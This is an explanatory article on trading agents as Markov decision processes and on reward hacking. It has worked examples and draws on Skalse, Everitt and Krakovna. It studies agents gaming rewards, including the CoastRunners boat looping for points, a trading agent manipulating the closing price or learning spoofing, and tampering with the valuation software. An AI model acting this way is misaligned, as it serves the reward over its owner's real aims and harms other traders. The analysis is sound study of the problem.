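# Specifying what a trading agent should maximise: Markov decision processes and reward hacking

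## Trading as a Markov decision process, and what reward hacking is

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice. At each step, an agent is in some state, picks an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state that depends partly on the action and partly on chance. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains programs on such problems by trial and error, shifting them towards actions that brought more reward. Researchers in finance use it to build programs that trade stocks. Trading fits the model naturally because a program takes in prices and places orders, and its account then grows or shrinks.

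The reward is the hard part to specify. Training pushes the agent to increase this number, which is only a proxy for what the people who deploy it want, perhaps savings that grow legally and without a ruinous year. Sometimes an agent finds a way to increase the reward that does nothing for those people, or harms them. AI researchers call this reward hacking, and they have mostly studied it in video games, simulated robots and language models. Trading is an instructive place to look for it because profit seems at first like a goal that nobody could specify wrongly.

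### The parts of the model

In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a CFA Institute Research Foundation guide for investment managers, Halperin, Kolm and Ritter (2025) define an MDP by its states, actions, transition probabilities, reward function and discount factor. They define the policy and the cumulative reward in terms of these components.

| Term | General meaning | In stock trading |
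|---|---|---|
| State | The information the agent has when it chooses | Cash, share prices, shares held |
| Action | What the agent can do | Buy, sell or hold |
| Transition probabilities | How likely each next state is, given the present state and action | How prices move, and how an order changes cash and holdings |
| Reward | A number that follows each step | Change in the value of the account |
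| Discount factor (γ, between 0 and 1) | The weight of a reward one step later, relative to one now | How much tomorrow's profit counts today |
| Policy | The rule that picks an action in each state | The trading strategy |
| Cumulative reward | The discounted sum of rewards over an episode | With γ = 1, the total change in account value |

The cumulative reward is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected value of that sum. Small differences in γ matter over many steps. In *Financial Trading as a Game*, Huang (2018) trained a currency-trading agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and a step of 15 minutes, so a reward one day (96 steps) later counted for about 38% of an immediate one. Reinforcement-learning texts call the discounted sum the "return", which in finance means the percentage gain on an investment, so readers from one field can easily misread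 the other's papers.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading* (Wang and Zhang, 2026; manuscript dated 2021) describes a typical Markov decision process for stock trading. Its agents traded 20 large American companies once a day. The state held the cash balance and, for each company, the closing price, the number of shares held and statistics about past prices. An action was a whole number of shares to buy or sell in each stock, up to a fixed maximum. The reward was the portfolio's value after the step minus its value before, v′ − v.

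The same template covers narrower jobs, such as Halperin and colleagues' example of an agent that must sell 100,000 shares within an hour. Its state includes the shares and minutes left, and its action is how many shares to sell now. The reward is the price received minus two penalties, one for pushing the price down and one for the risk of holding unsold shares. Someone has to choose the weight of each penalty.

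### A worked example

In a simple example, an agent can hold either no shares or one share of a single stock. The share price is 100 dollars on day 1, 104 on day 2 and 103 on day 3. Each purchase or sale has a transaction cost of 2 dollars. The agent starts with no shares and decides at the close of days 1 and 2 whether to hold one. The account value on day 3 includes any share at its market price. The reward for each step is the change in account value, and γ is 1.

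The way to solve it is to start from the last decision and work backwards.

| Decision | Shares held before | Choice | Reward for this step | Best total afterwards | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 0 | Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Day 2 | 0 | Buy | −2 − 1 = −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Day 2 | 1 | Keep | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Day 2 | 1 | Sell | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Day 1 | 0 | Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Day 1 | 0 | Buy | −2 + 4 = 2 | −1 | 1 |

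The best policy is to buy on day 1 and then sit through a fall that the agent can foresee, because selling costs 2 dollars and the fall costs only 1. It ends 1 dollar ahead. The backward step is the Bellman equation, the central tool for solving MDPs:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ expected reward + γ × expected V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the best expected cumulative reward obtainable from state s, and s′ is the next state. Reinforcement learning is needed when there are too many states for a table, or when nobody knows the transition probabilities. Both are true in a stock market.

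A small change to the rules can change the best plan. If the agent had to sell on day 3, paying another 2 dollars to do so, the plan above would lose 1 dollar. The agent could then do no better than break even, for example by never trading.

Adding chance, on the other hand, may not change the best policy. If the price on day 3 is instead 110 or 96, with equal probability, the average is still 103. The expected rewards and the best policy therefore stay the same, although the account's owner now has an even chance of losing 6 dollars. Halperin and colleagues call this standard form of reinforcement learning risk-neutral and consider it often inadequate for finance, especially when the reward is pure profit.

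### What the Markov assumption demands

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. Whether a trading model satisfies this depends largely on what the developer includes in the state.

Suppose the state contains only today's price, 104, and the agent's holdings. If shares that have just risen tend to keep rising for a few days, the price is likely to move differently after rising from 100 than after falling from 108. The agent cannot distinguish these cases, so it has to treat them alike. Adding yesterday's price to the state fixes this. A moving average, such as the mean price over the last 20 days, roughly fixes it too, by summarising a stretch of history in one number. Halperin and colleagues point out that the Markov assumption looks restrictive for finance, but that developers can often satisfy it by including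 enough information in the state.

This is why the states in trading papers are so large. Huang's has 198 numbers: the eight latest changes in price and in trading volume for each of 12 currency pairs, plus three numbers for the time and three for the agent's own position. Wang and Zhang add fourteen indicator values, including moving averages over 20, 60 and 120 days. *Financial Context-Rich Strategy for Actor-Critic based Agents* (2026) adds a measure of sentiment about each stock, and the state in *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) has ten numbers per stock plus one more. Holdings belong in the state too, because trading costs make the right action depend on what the agent already holds. On day 2 of the worked example, an agent with one share should keep it and an agent with none should not buy one, even though both face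 the same price and have the same forecast.

No list of features makes the Markov assumption strictly true, because a trader cannot see other traders' intentions or news that has not come out yet. For such cases, Halperin and colleagues recommend a partially observable MDP, in which the agent keeps a probability distribution over the states it might be in, though they note that these are much harder to solve. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) also lists a less discussed assumption behind MDPs, stationarity, which means that the transition probabilities stay the same over time. Markets are not stationary, so the patterns an agent learns from the prices of 2000 to 2018, as Wang and Zhang's did, may not hold in later years.

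Many trading models also assume that the agent is too small to affect the market. In *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026), the agent pays 0.2% whenever it changes position, but its actions do not influence future market states. Huang makes the same assumption, which is useful because if prices would have been the same whatever the agent did, one observed price change gives the reward for every action, including those the agent did not take. The assumption is close to true for someone trading a few hundred shares of a large company, but Huang concedes that a powerful enough agent can alter the market.

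### Orders, positions and the Sharpe ratio

An agent's action reaches the market as an order. *Understanding Order Types*, a bulletin from the SEC, the American securities regulator, describes market, limit and stop orders. A market order buys or sells at once at the best available price. A limit order trades only at a stated price or better, so it may never trade. A stop order becomes a market order once the stock reaches a stated price. The exchange keeps unfilled limit orders in an order book. The bid is the highest price a buyer in the book offers, the ask is the lowest price a seller will accept, and the spread is the gap between them. Anyone who buys and immediately sells with market orders loses the spread, so Huang uses it as the cost of trading.

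The best price in the order book applies to only a limited number of shares. In the SEC's example, an investor orders 1,000 shares when the best price is $3.00; 500 trade at that price, and the other 500 trade at a higher price.

A trader who owns a stock is long and gains when the price rises. To go short, a trader borrows shares, sells them and must buy them back later, so the trader gains when the price falls. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy (a call) or sell (a put) an asset at a fixed price. The seller of the option receives a payment, the premium, in exchange for taking on an obligation. *Options*, from FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, explains that the seller of a put must buy the asset at the agreed price if the holder exercises the option. Selling options can therefore bring in small, steady sums for a long time and then produce one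 large loss.

Volatility is the size of the swings in an investment's returns, usually their standard deviation. It is the denominator of the most common measure of performance adjusted for risk, the Sharpe ratio, which the economist William Sharpe proposed in 1966:

Sharpe ratio = E[R − F] / SD[R − F]

R is the portfolio's return over a period, F is the risk-free rate (what the money would have earned in something like short-term government debt), E is the average and SD is the standard deviation. A strategy whose daily return beats the risk-free rate by 0.05% on average, with a standard deviation of 1%, has a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.05. *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026) follows the usual practice of multiplying the daily figure by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, which gives about 0.8. The square root is used because over 252 days the average gain grows 252-fold and the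 standard deviation only about 16-fold, provided that one day's return doesn't help predict the next.

Dividing by volatility removes the effect of betting more. Wang and Zhang tested a strategy based on price forecasts with and without leverage (trading with borrowed money). Leverage raised its annual return from 17% to 34% and its largest peak-to-trough fall from 9.6% to 19.1%, but the Sharpe ratio stayed at 1.19.

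The Sharpe ratio penalises sudden gains as much as sudden losses, which *Portfolio Optimization under Heavy Tails and Asymmetric Volatility* (2026) gives as a reason to add other measures. Fund managers can also inflate the ratio without investing any better. It does not fit easily into an MDP, because the Bellman equation needs rewards that add up step by step, and a Sharpe ratio is calculated from a whole record of returns and has no value for a single day. *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reviews earlier methods and finds that they could not guarantee the best policy overall, only one better than similar policies.

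### Misspecified rewards and reward hacking

Huang takes as a premise the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be described as maximising expected future reward. Even if this is true, the developer still has to find the right reward. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the rewards that would encourage the intended task from the rewards the agent actually receives. The intended objective is what the people who deploy the agent want from it, including what they never wrote down, and the proxy reward is the one the agent trains on. The reward is misspecified when the two do not match, even if no agent ever exploits the mismatch. Reward hacking occurs when an agent does exploit it, raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the intended objective or fails to serve it.

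OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the now-standard example of reward hacking. OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets reappeared after each hit. It circled there indefinitely, catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the race, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

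The worked example can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the developer forgets trading costs, so the proxy reward counts only price changes. The best policy under that reward is to buy on day 1 and sell on day 2, which scores 4, while keeping the share scores 3. But if the broker charges 2 dollars a trade, buying and selling earns nothing, and keeping the share earns 1 dollar. The agent has not malfunctioned, because it maximised the reward it was given. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats a proxy as open to hacking if, as here, it ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward.

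Real cases are less clean, because the intended objective is seldom written down. Wang and Zhang trained their agents on change in portfolio value and then compared them on several measures, including the Sharpe ratio and the largest fall from a peak. The agent with the highest annual return, 55.5%, also suffered a fall of 33.5%. Another returned 39% with a fall of 24%. Did the first agent hack its reward? For an investor who could bear the fall, it simply did better. For one who would have panicked and sold at the bottom, it bought proxy reward with a risk that the reward did not count. (The comparison is thin in any case, with two years of test data and no figures on how much results varied between training runs.)

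Surprising behaviour doesn't prove hacking either. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare the boat with Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts and proved pivotal in the game. Both came from the same search for reward. They see a spectrum between the two and know of no objective way to divide it, so someone who knows what the task was for has to judge. They also warn that better algorithms make a slight misspecification more dangerous, since a weak learner may never find the loophole.

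### Three kinds of failure

Krakovna and colleagues trace these failures to different places in the set-up, and the place matters because it determines the repair.

A flawed reward encourages the wrong behaviour. Examples include CoastRunners and a trading reward that counts profit but ignores risk the investor cares about. The developer has to change which behaviour earns reward.

A flawed environment lets the agent earn a sensible reward in ways that should not have been possible. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Rewarding movement was reasonable, but the simulated physics was wrong. A trading simulator has the same type of fault if it fills orders of any size at the last price, because an agent can learn to place enormous orders whose profits exist only in the simulator.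 Krakovna and colleagues argue that such bugs can also arise outside simulators, because they result from false assumptions about the domain, usually ones that never occurred to the designer, and these are common in the real world too.

Reward tampering occurs when an agent interferes with how its reward is measured instead of doing the task. Everitt and colleagues divide it into tampering with the reward function and tampering with the information that feeds it. They cite a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, which a capable agent could use to set its own score. Similarly, a trading agent with access to the software that values its account could alter either the valuation formula or the prices that go into it.

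Researchers disagree about the boundaries between these categories. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from "gaming" a reward function, while Skalse and colleagues count tampering as a special case of reward hacking. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 such incidents and other surprises, use only two categories, flawed rewards and under-constrained environments. They call the boundary between the two necessarily fuzzy because the reward and the environment specify the task together. They are right, since the same scoring in CoastRunners might have produced a decent racer if the lagoon had not been there. Similarly, the missing trading cost in the worked example can be seen as a flaw in the reward formula or in the environment, where the simulated broker charges nothing.

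*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) divides reward hacking in language models into four levels. One is the exploitation of an evaluator, such as a model trained to judge answers. A trading agent rewarded for actual profit has no such judge to exploit. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions against combining different mechanisms into a single rate of reward hacking, which is sound advice when they need different fixes.

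Some trades are hard to distinguish from reward tampering. For example, an agent holds a large number of shares, and its reward values them at the day's closing price. Just before the close, it buys a few more and pushes that price up. The purchase is a real trade, and the agent has not touched any software. But the trade's only use is to change the price used to calculate the reward, which comes close to what Everitt and colleagues mean by tampering with the reward function's input. A simulator that assumes the agent cannot move prices would never show this behaviour, and a reward based on account value would include the full gain from it.

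## Deciding what profit stands for

Before choosing a reward, a developer has to decide what the trading agent is for. Most owners want it to make money, but they also want it to keep losses to a level they can bear, trade legally, treat any clients fairly, and earn profits that last.

Profit can rise while any of these suffers. Selling put options, for example, brings in steady profit until one large loss. A broker's agent may learn to buy shares for the broker just before a client's large order pushes the price up, so the client pays more. If the reward covers only this month's profit, the agent has no reason to avoid trades that will get the firm banned from the exchange next month.

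Some rewards already include a few of these wishes. The reward in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) is profit after trading costs, divided by recent volatility, minus a penalty for holding shares during a crash. The paper's most cautious type of trader also loses reward for volatile results and frequent trading.

A long enough account record will show large losses and short-lived profits, but it may never show illegality or harm to clients, because a dollar taken from a client adds as much to the balance as a dollar earned from a good forecast. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) draws on agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, and concludes that developers should train an AI agent to be loyal to its principal (the person it acts for) except where loyalty would break the law. A broker therefore has to decide whether the agent's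 principal is the broker or the client.

### When a proxy is hackable

The test of opposite rankings that Skalse and colleagues apply to a proxy has an exact form. Write J(π) for the expected cumulative reward of policy π, and suppose that some "true" reward would express the intended objective perfectly. The proxy and the true reward are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

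J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A proxy and a true reward form an unhackable pair if no switch from one policy to another raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. A switch that raises the proxy and leaves the true reward unchanged does not count as hacking.

The table below gives invented scores for three policies, in thousands of dollars a year. The intended objective is profit minus what the owner would pay to avoid the policy's other consequences.

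| Policy | Profit (proxy) | Intended objective |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly cash | 2 | 2 |
| Diversified shares | 6 | 6 |
| Diversified shares, plus buying at the close to push up the price | 9 | −4 |

Switching from diversified shares to the closing-price policy raises profit by 3 and lowers the intended objective by 10, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the closing-price policy is removed, perhaps by blocking orders in the last minutes of the day, the pair becomes unhackable, although neither reward has changed. Diversified shares beat cash on both measures, and no remaining switch raises one and lowers the other. Removing diversified shares instead would leave the pair hackable, because the closing-price policy also earns more than cash and is worth less to the owner.

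Comparing only two policies can be useful in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to a set containing only the best policy under the current proxy and a reference policy. For a trading firm, the reference could be the strategy the agent would replace.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Real agents choose among far more than three policies. There are infinitely many stochastic policies, which pick actions at random with fixed probabilities, such as buying 30% of the time in a given state. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only in the trivial cases where one reward gives every policy the same score or both rank the policies in the same order.

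The proof depends on how policies earn reward. For each state and action, one can count how often a policy is expected to take that action in that state, giving later occasions less weight through the discount factor. These numbers are the policy's visit counts, F. The value of the policy is then

J(π) = sum over all states s and actions a of R(s, a) × F(s, a)

The total is calculated like a shopping bill, with rewards as prices and visit counts as quantities. It is linear in the visit counts, so a given change in them always changes the total by the same amount.

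Suppose an agent can hold stock X, stock Y or cash each day. Ignoring discounting, a day in either stock earns 1 dollar on average and a day in cash earns nothing. The owner finds Y slightly riskier and values a day in it at only 90 cents. If the agent swaps 95 days in X and 5 days in cash for 100 days in Y, profit rises by 5 dollars (100 − 95), but the value to the owner falls by 5 dollars (90 − 95). Whenever two rewards rank policies differently, the full set of stochastic policies contains a pair for which switching from one policy to the other raises one reward and lowers the other.

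Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds if we consider only the policies whose proxy reward is close to the maximum, or only those that are almost deterministic.

A finite set of policies is different, because it may not contain the policies that the harmful exchange requires. If states and actions are finite, the deterministic policies form such a set. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward and any finite set of policies, there is another reward that is unhackable with the first, is not constant, and does not rank the policies identically. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. Two points always lie on a line, so when only two policies are left, the trivial cases are the only unhackable ones. The shortened table is a trivial case, since both measures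 rank diversified shares above cash.

Adding a third lawful policy gives a less trivial case. Suppose putting everything into one stock earns the same average profit as diversified shares, 6, but with larger swings, so the owner values it at 4. These two policies earn equal profit, although the owner ranks them differently. Still, no switch among the three policies raises profit and lowers the intended objective, so profit and the intended objective are an unhackable pair.

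This no longer holds if the agent can randomise. If it chooses diversified shares with probability ¾ and cash with probability ¼ at the start, it scores 5 on both measures. Switching from that mixture to the single stock raises profit from 5 to 6 and lowers the intended objective from 5 to 4. Even without randomising, an agent that maximises profit has no reason to prefer diversified shares to the single stock, which is a problem for the owner that the definition does not cover.

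### How much the theorem should worry a developer

Taken literally, the theorem implies that nearly every reward anyone has used is hackable. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It treats a loss of 5 dollars the same as a loss of everything, and it counts pairs of policies that may never arise in training. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that we can know a pair of reward functions is hackable without knowing whether the agent's final policy is good or bad, let alone catastrophic.

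Skalse and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, counting a reversal only if it lowers the true reward by more than a set amount. With a tolerance of 1,000 dollars, the exchange between X and Y would not count, but the closing-price policy would, because it costs the owner 10,000 dollars.

They also offer a rule of thumb, using the example of a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning two of the rooms is unhackable, at least if the robot's policy is just a choice of which rooms to clean. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A reward can safely leave things out if, taken together, they matter less than any single thing it includes. Profit fails this test for most owners, because it omits legality, and a criminal charge matters more to them than a good day's trading.

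### Is market manipulation reward hacking?

The closing-price policy scores −4 in the table only on the assumption that its owner objects to manipulation. An owner who cared only about profit would score it at 9. The two columns would then be identical, and reward hacking would be impossible by definition.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, give a hypothetical example of reward hacking in which an agent rewarded for making money on the stock market might earn the most through illegal manipulation, such as spoofing or quote stuffing (flooding an exchange with orders to slow other traders down). *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) cites a simulation in which an agent found that spoofing was the most profitable policy. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*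 (2026) calls learned manipulation "closely related" to reward misspecification.

Misspecification is a mismatch between the reward and what the designer wanted, so the example from Ngo and colleagues works only if the designer wanted the agent to obey the law. American company law gives some support for that assumption. H2O's *Illegality* (2024), a page from an online legal casebook, rejects the common belief that directors must maximise profit even by breaking the law. It notes that even the broadest company charters permit only lawful purposes, and that Milton Friedman, the economist best known for defending profit as the purpose of business, expected companies to follow society's basic rules. Allen Matkins' *What Vice Chancellor Strine Got Wrong In Massey Energy Co* quotes a blunter statement by the Delaware judge Leo Strine in a 2011 case: "Delaware law does not charter law breakers".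 If a company's charter limits it to lawful purposes, a reward of pure profit leaves out part of its written purpose.

But this shows what the law requires owners to want, and some of them want something else. Uebler (2008), in *Shareholder Police Power*, an article on directors' duty to obey the law, starts from the premise that breaking it sometimes pays. He quotes a condition from the legal scholar Franklin Gevurtz: crime pays if the illegal profit times the chance of escaping detection exceeds the penalty times the chance of getting caught. In the table, manipulation adds 3,000 dollars to profit. With a 10% chance of getting caught and a penalty of 20,000 dollars, the calculation is

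0.9 × 3,000 = 2,700 > 0.1 × 20,000 = 2,000

so manipulation pays. Companies sometimes behave as if they had done this sum. In Uebler's example, the delivery company UPS let its drivers run up more than 1.5 million dollars in New York parking tickets in 1994.

A few scholars have defended such behaviour. Easterbrook and Fischel (1982), in *Antitrust Suits by Targets of Tender Offers*, argued that managers may not pursue their own idea of the public interest at investors' expense. According to Mokhiber's hostile account in *Rotten to the Core*, they also held that managers should break rules when doing so is profitable. The American Law Institute, an influential body of judges and lawyers, disagrees. Uebler quotes its position that, with few exceptions, a company cannot treat a fine as the price of permission to break the law.

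If profit really was the goal, a manipulating agent has done its job and the fault lies elsewhere. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it pursues the goals of society, counting everyone it affects. They imagine a developer, Mark, whose recommendation system maximises engagement on a social network, and they give two versions of the case that differ only in what Mark wants. In one, he learns that the system is making users more polarised and carries on, which they class as a failure of social alignment. In the other, he is dismayed by what the system does, and they use this to illustrate how hard it is to choose the right goal, which is a problem of direct alignment.

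The agent's behaviour alone also cannot show whether it is reward hacking. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* includes an agent deliberately designed as a "manipulator", which gives little weight to later rewards and earns a bonus whenever it changes its position. When this agent trades in and out rapidly, it does what its designers wanted, so this is not reward hacking.

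Whether manipulation counts as reward hacking depends on the owner. A useful test is whether the owner would give up the money even if nobody could find out. Regret after a fine is weak evidence that they would. If they would, the manipulation is reward hacking; otherwise, the agent has served its owner at other people's expense. Ngo and colleagues are probably right about the typical case, since a developer who writes "profit" is more likely to have left the law unmentioned than to have rejected it. But calling every case reward hacking would excuse owners who got what they wanted.

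### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to an employment contract, which helps explain why a developer might leave out something as important as the law. A complete contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation, much as a reward function assigns a number to every action in every state. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that nobody can write such a contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are likewise "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

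Several of their reasons also apply to trading. The developer may not have foreseen that the agent could push up the closing price, or may have foreseen it but decided that a safeguard would take too long to build. Some of the developer's wishes, such as not misleading other traders, are hard to measure. The developer may also plan to start with a small account and revise the reward later.

People routinely work under incomplete contracts. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example, a worker is paid for each box carried across a room, and a vase is in the way. The contract has no term about vases, but the worker walks around it because law and custom supply an implied term against breaking things. A robot with the same reward knocks it over. A human trader whose bonus depends only on profit knows that spoofing could end in dismissal or prison, but a trading agent with that bonus as its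 reward has only profit to guide it.

This explains why an owner's silence about the law does not necessarily mean permission to break it. It does not prove that every owner wanted the implied term, as the parking tickets show. But if an owner expected lawful trading, leaving out that constraint is a form of reward misspecification rather than an alternative to it.

One solution from contract theory is to "sell the firm to the agent", so that the decision-maker keeps all the gains and bears all the losses. A reward of pure profit resembles this, but it usually omits costs that fall on the owner, such as fines and lost clients. The solution also requires an agent with enough wealth to bear the losses. If training episodes end when the account reaches zero, the reward excludes any further debt to the broker, which the owner would still have to pay.

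Another result is that when some tasks in a job are easier to measure than others, a weaker incentive for the measurable tasks can produce better work overall. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a garage that paid mechanics for completed repairs and so encouraged them to recommend unnecessary ones. A broker who cannot measure fair treatment of clients might therefore do better to stop rewarding profit above a certain level, even though profit is the easiest thing to measure.

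### What to fix

If the owner wanted lawful trading, the specification should be changed. Excluding manipulative policies altogether fits the intended objective better than subtracting expected fines from the reward, because paying a fine would not make manipulation acceptable to this owner. With expected fines subtracted, manipulation would still come out 700 dollars ahead in the example above. Excluding manipulative policies also removes the third row of the table.

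If profit was the owner's whole aim, a more accurate reward will not stop the manipulation. Korinek and Balwit argue that problems of social alignment require governance, including enforcement of existing rules against developers and operators. In the example, manipulation would stop being profitable only if the penalty exceeded 27,000 dollars or the chance of getting caught exceeded about 13%. Even then, an agent trained in a simulator with no regulator would keep manipulating, so the penalty works by giving the owner a reason to change the reward or block the policy.

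Sometimes the law itself is inadequate. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that large numbers of sophisticated agents could learn to get around rules designed to stop human manipulators, and asks how AI systems could follow the spirit of the law as well as its letter. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) doubts that laws written by and for humans are always a suitable target for much more capable systems. "Obey the law" is therefore another proxy, and an agent could satisfy it while still distorting prices. An owner who wants honest trading has to specify more than legality, and regulators are responsible for closing the gap for other owners.

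## Turning the aim into a reward at every step

Once the owner has decided what the agent is for, the developer has to turn that aim into a numerical reward for every step of trading. Even if the aim is simply profit, the developer has to choose when to count a gain and how heavily to weigh a loss. Agents trained on the same prices can behave very differently depending on these choices.

### Realised or marked profit

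Suppose an agent buys a share at 100 dollars and the price rises to 110. If the reward is realised profit, the agent earns nothing until it sells. If the reward is marked profit, it earns 10 dollars as the price rises and nothing more when it sells at 110. The two are linked by the unrealised profit U, which is the gain or loss on positions still open:

marked profit over a step = realised profit over the step + change in U

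When the agent sells, realised profit is 10 and U falls from 10 to 0, so marked profit for that step is 0. *Integrating Tick-level Data and Periodical Signal for High-frequency Market Making* (2023) builds its reward from these two parts and subtracts a penalty for large holdings.

Over a whole episode, the changes in U cancel except at the two ends. For an agent that starts with no positions,

total marked profit = total realised profit + U at the end

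If the agent also finishes with no positions, the totals are equal whatever it did in between.

This is a case of potential-based reward shaping. Shaping means adding extra rewards to help an agent learn, and the danger is that the agent learns to collect the extras instead of doing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The best policy stays the same if the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

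γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, can be any function of the state. Here Φ is the unrealised profit and γ is 1. An agent that goes round in a circle and returns to the state it started from gains nothing from the extra rewards, because they add up to zero. A bonus of 1 dollar for every profitable sale lacks this property. An agent could sell after each small rise and buy back at once, collecting bonuses while trading costs drained the account. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any change that does not have the potential-based form can make a worse policy look best unless the developer knows more about the MDP.

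If marking doesn't change the best policy, its benefit is faster learning. Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a market maker, a trader that continuously offers both to buy and to sell and earns the spread. Their agent made 20 decisions in a ten-minute episode. Without marking, a loss from a price move would have affected the reward only at the end of the episode, and the agent would have struggled to learn which decision caused it. Marking also makes the rewards add up to the change in the portfolio's value, which people usually use to judge the agent afterwards (*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, 2026).

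The condition about finishing with no positions matters because, without it, an agent rewarded for realised profit can keep losses out of its reward by not selling. Suppose a share costs 100 dollars and will move to either 110 or 90, with equal probability, and then stay there until the episode ends. Buying it earns nothing on average. But the agent can sell after a rise, for a reward of 10, and keep the share after a fall, for a reward of 0, even though its account has lost 10 dollars. Its expected reward is 5 dollars a share, so it will buy as many shares as it can.

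Forcing the agent to sell everything at the end removes this loophole, because it then takes a loss of 10 after a fall and its expected reward drops to zero. Cheridito and Weiss closed their agent's remaining position with a market order, so the reward included the cost of closing it. Valuing the holding at the current price without selling it also counts the loss, but may overvalue a large holding that nobody would buy at that price.

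Discounting weakens forced closing. With γ at 0.99, a 10-dollar loss counts as only 3.66 dollars if the agent puts it off for 100 steps. The agent can therefore raise its reward by taking gains early and losses late, even if every position eventually closes. This may have happened in Sadighian's *Extending Deep Reinforcement Learning Frameworks in Cryptocurrency Market Making* (2020). His agents traded Bitcoin in 24-hour episodes and had to close all positions at the end of each day. Those rewarded for changes in realised profit still held positions for long periods, whatever the gains or losses on paper. Sadighian attributes this to the infrequent reward, but his γ was 0.99 and a day had about 5,000 steps or more, so a loss postponed by 500 steps counted for less than 1% of its value. Under marked profit, a loss counts when the price falls, so the agent gains nothing by waiting to sell.

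### Wealth or the logarithm of wealth

An owner who wants the account to grow could mean the average outcome or the typical one, and these can be very different. For example, suppose a bet pays even money and wins 60% of the time, and the agent chooses what share of its wealth to stake in each of ten rounds.

If a bet has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it, each dollar staked returns 1.20 dollars on average, so an agent that maximises expected wealth stakes everything every time. After ten rounds, its expected wealth is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.19, times its starting wealth. But a single loss leaves it with nothing, and it has only a 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of winning all ten rounds. The whole average comes from that rare case, in which it ends with 1,024 times its starting wealth.

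An agent that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth behaves differently, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If it stakes a share f, its log wealth changes in each round by an average of

0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

This is highest where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. Gamblers know this rule as the Kelly criterion.

| Share staked | Expected wealth after ten rounds | Median wealth after ten rounds | Average change in log wealth per round |
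|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.22 | 1.16 | 0.015 |
| 20% | 1.48 | 1.22 | 0.020 |
| 50% | 2.59 | 0.71 | −0.034 |
| 100% | 6.19 | 0 | minus infinity |

Raising the stake always raises expected wealth, but an agent that stakes half its wealth on this favourable bet will usually lose money.

Log wealth is easy to turn into a reward for each step. *The use of Reinforcement Learning in Algorithmic Trading* (Bertašius, 2025), a bachelor's thesis that compares several trading rewards, defines this reward as ln(E after the step / E before it), where E is the account's value. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the log of the account's total growth.

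The formula also fixes how cautious the agent is, and the owner may want a different level of caution. An agent staking 20% still has a 37% chance of being behind after ten rounds. Choosing the right stake also requires knowing the odds. If the true chance of winning were 50%, staking 20% would typically shrink the account by about 2% a round.

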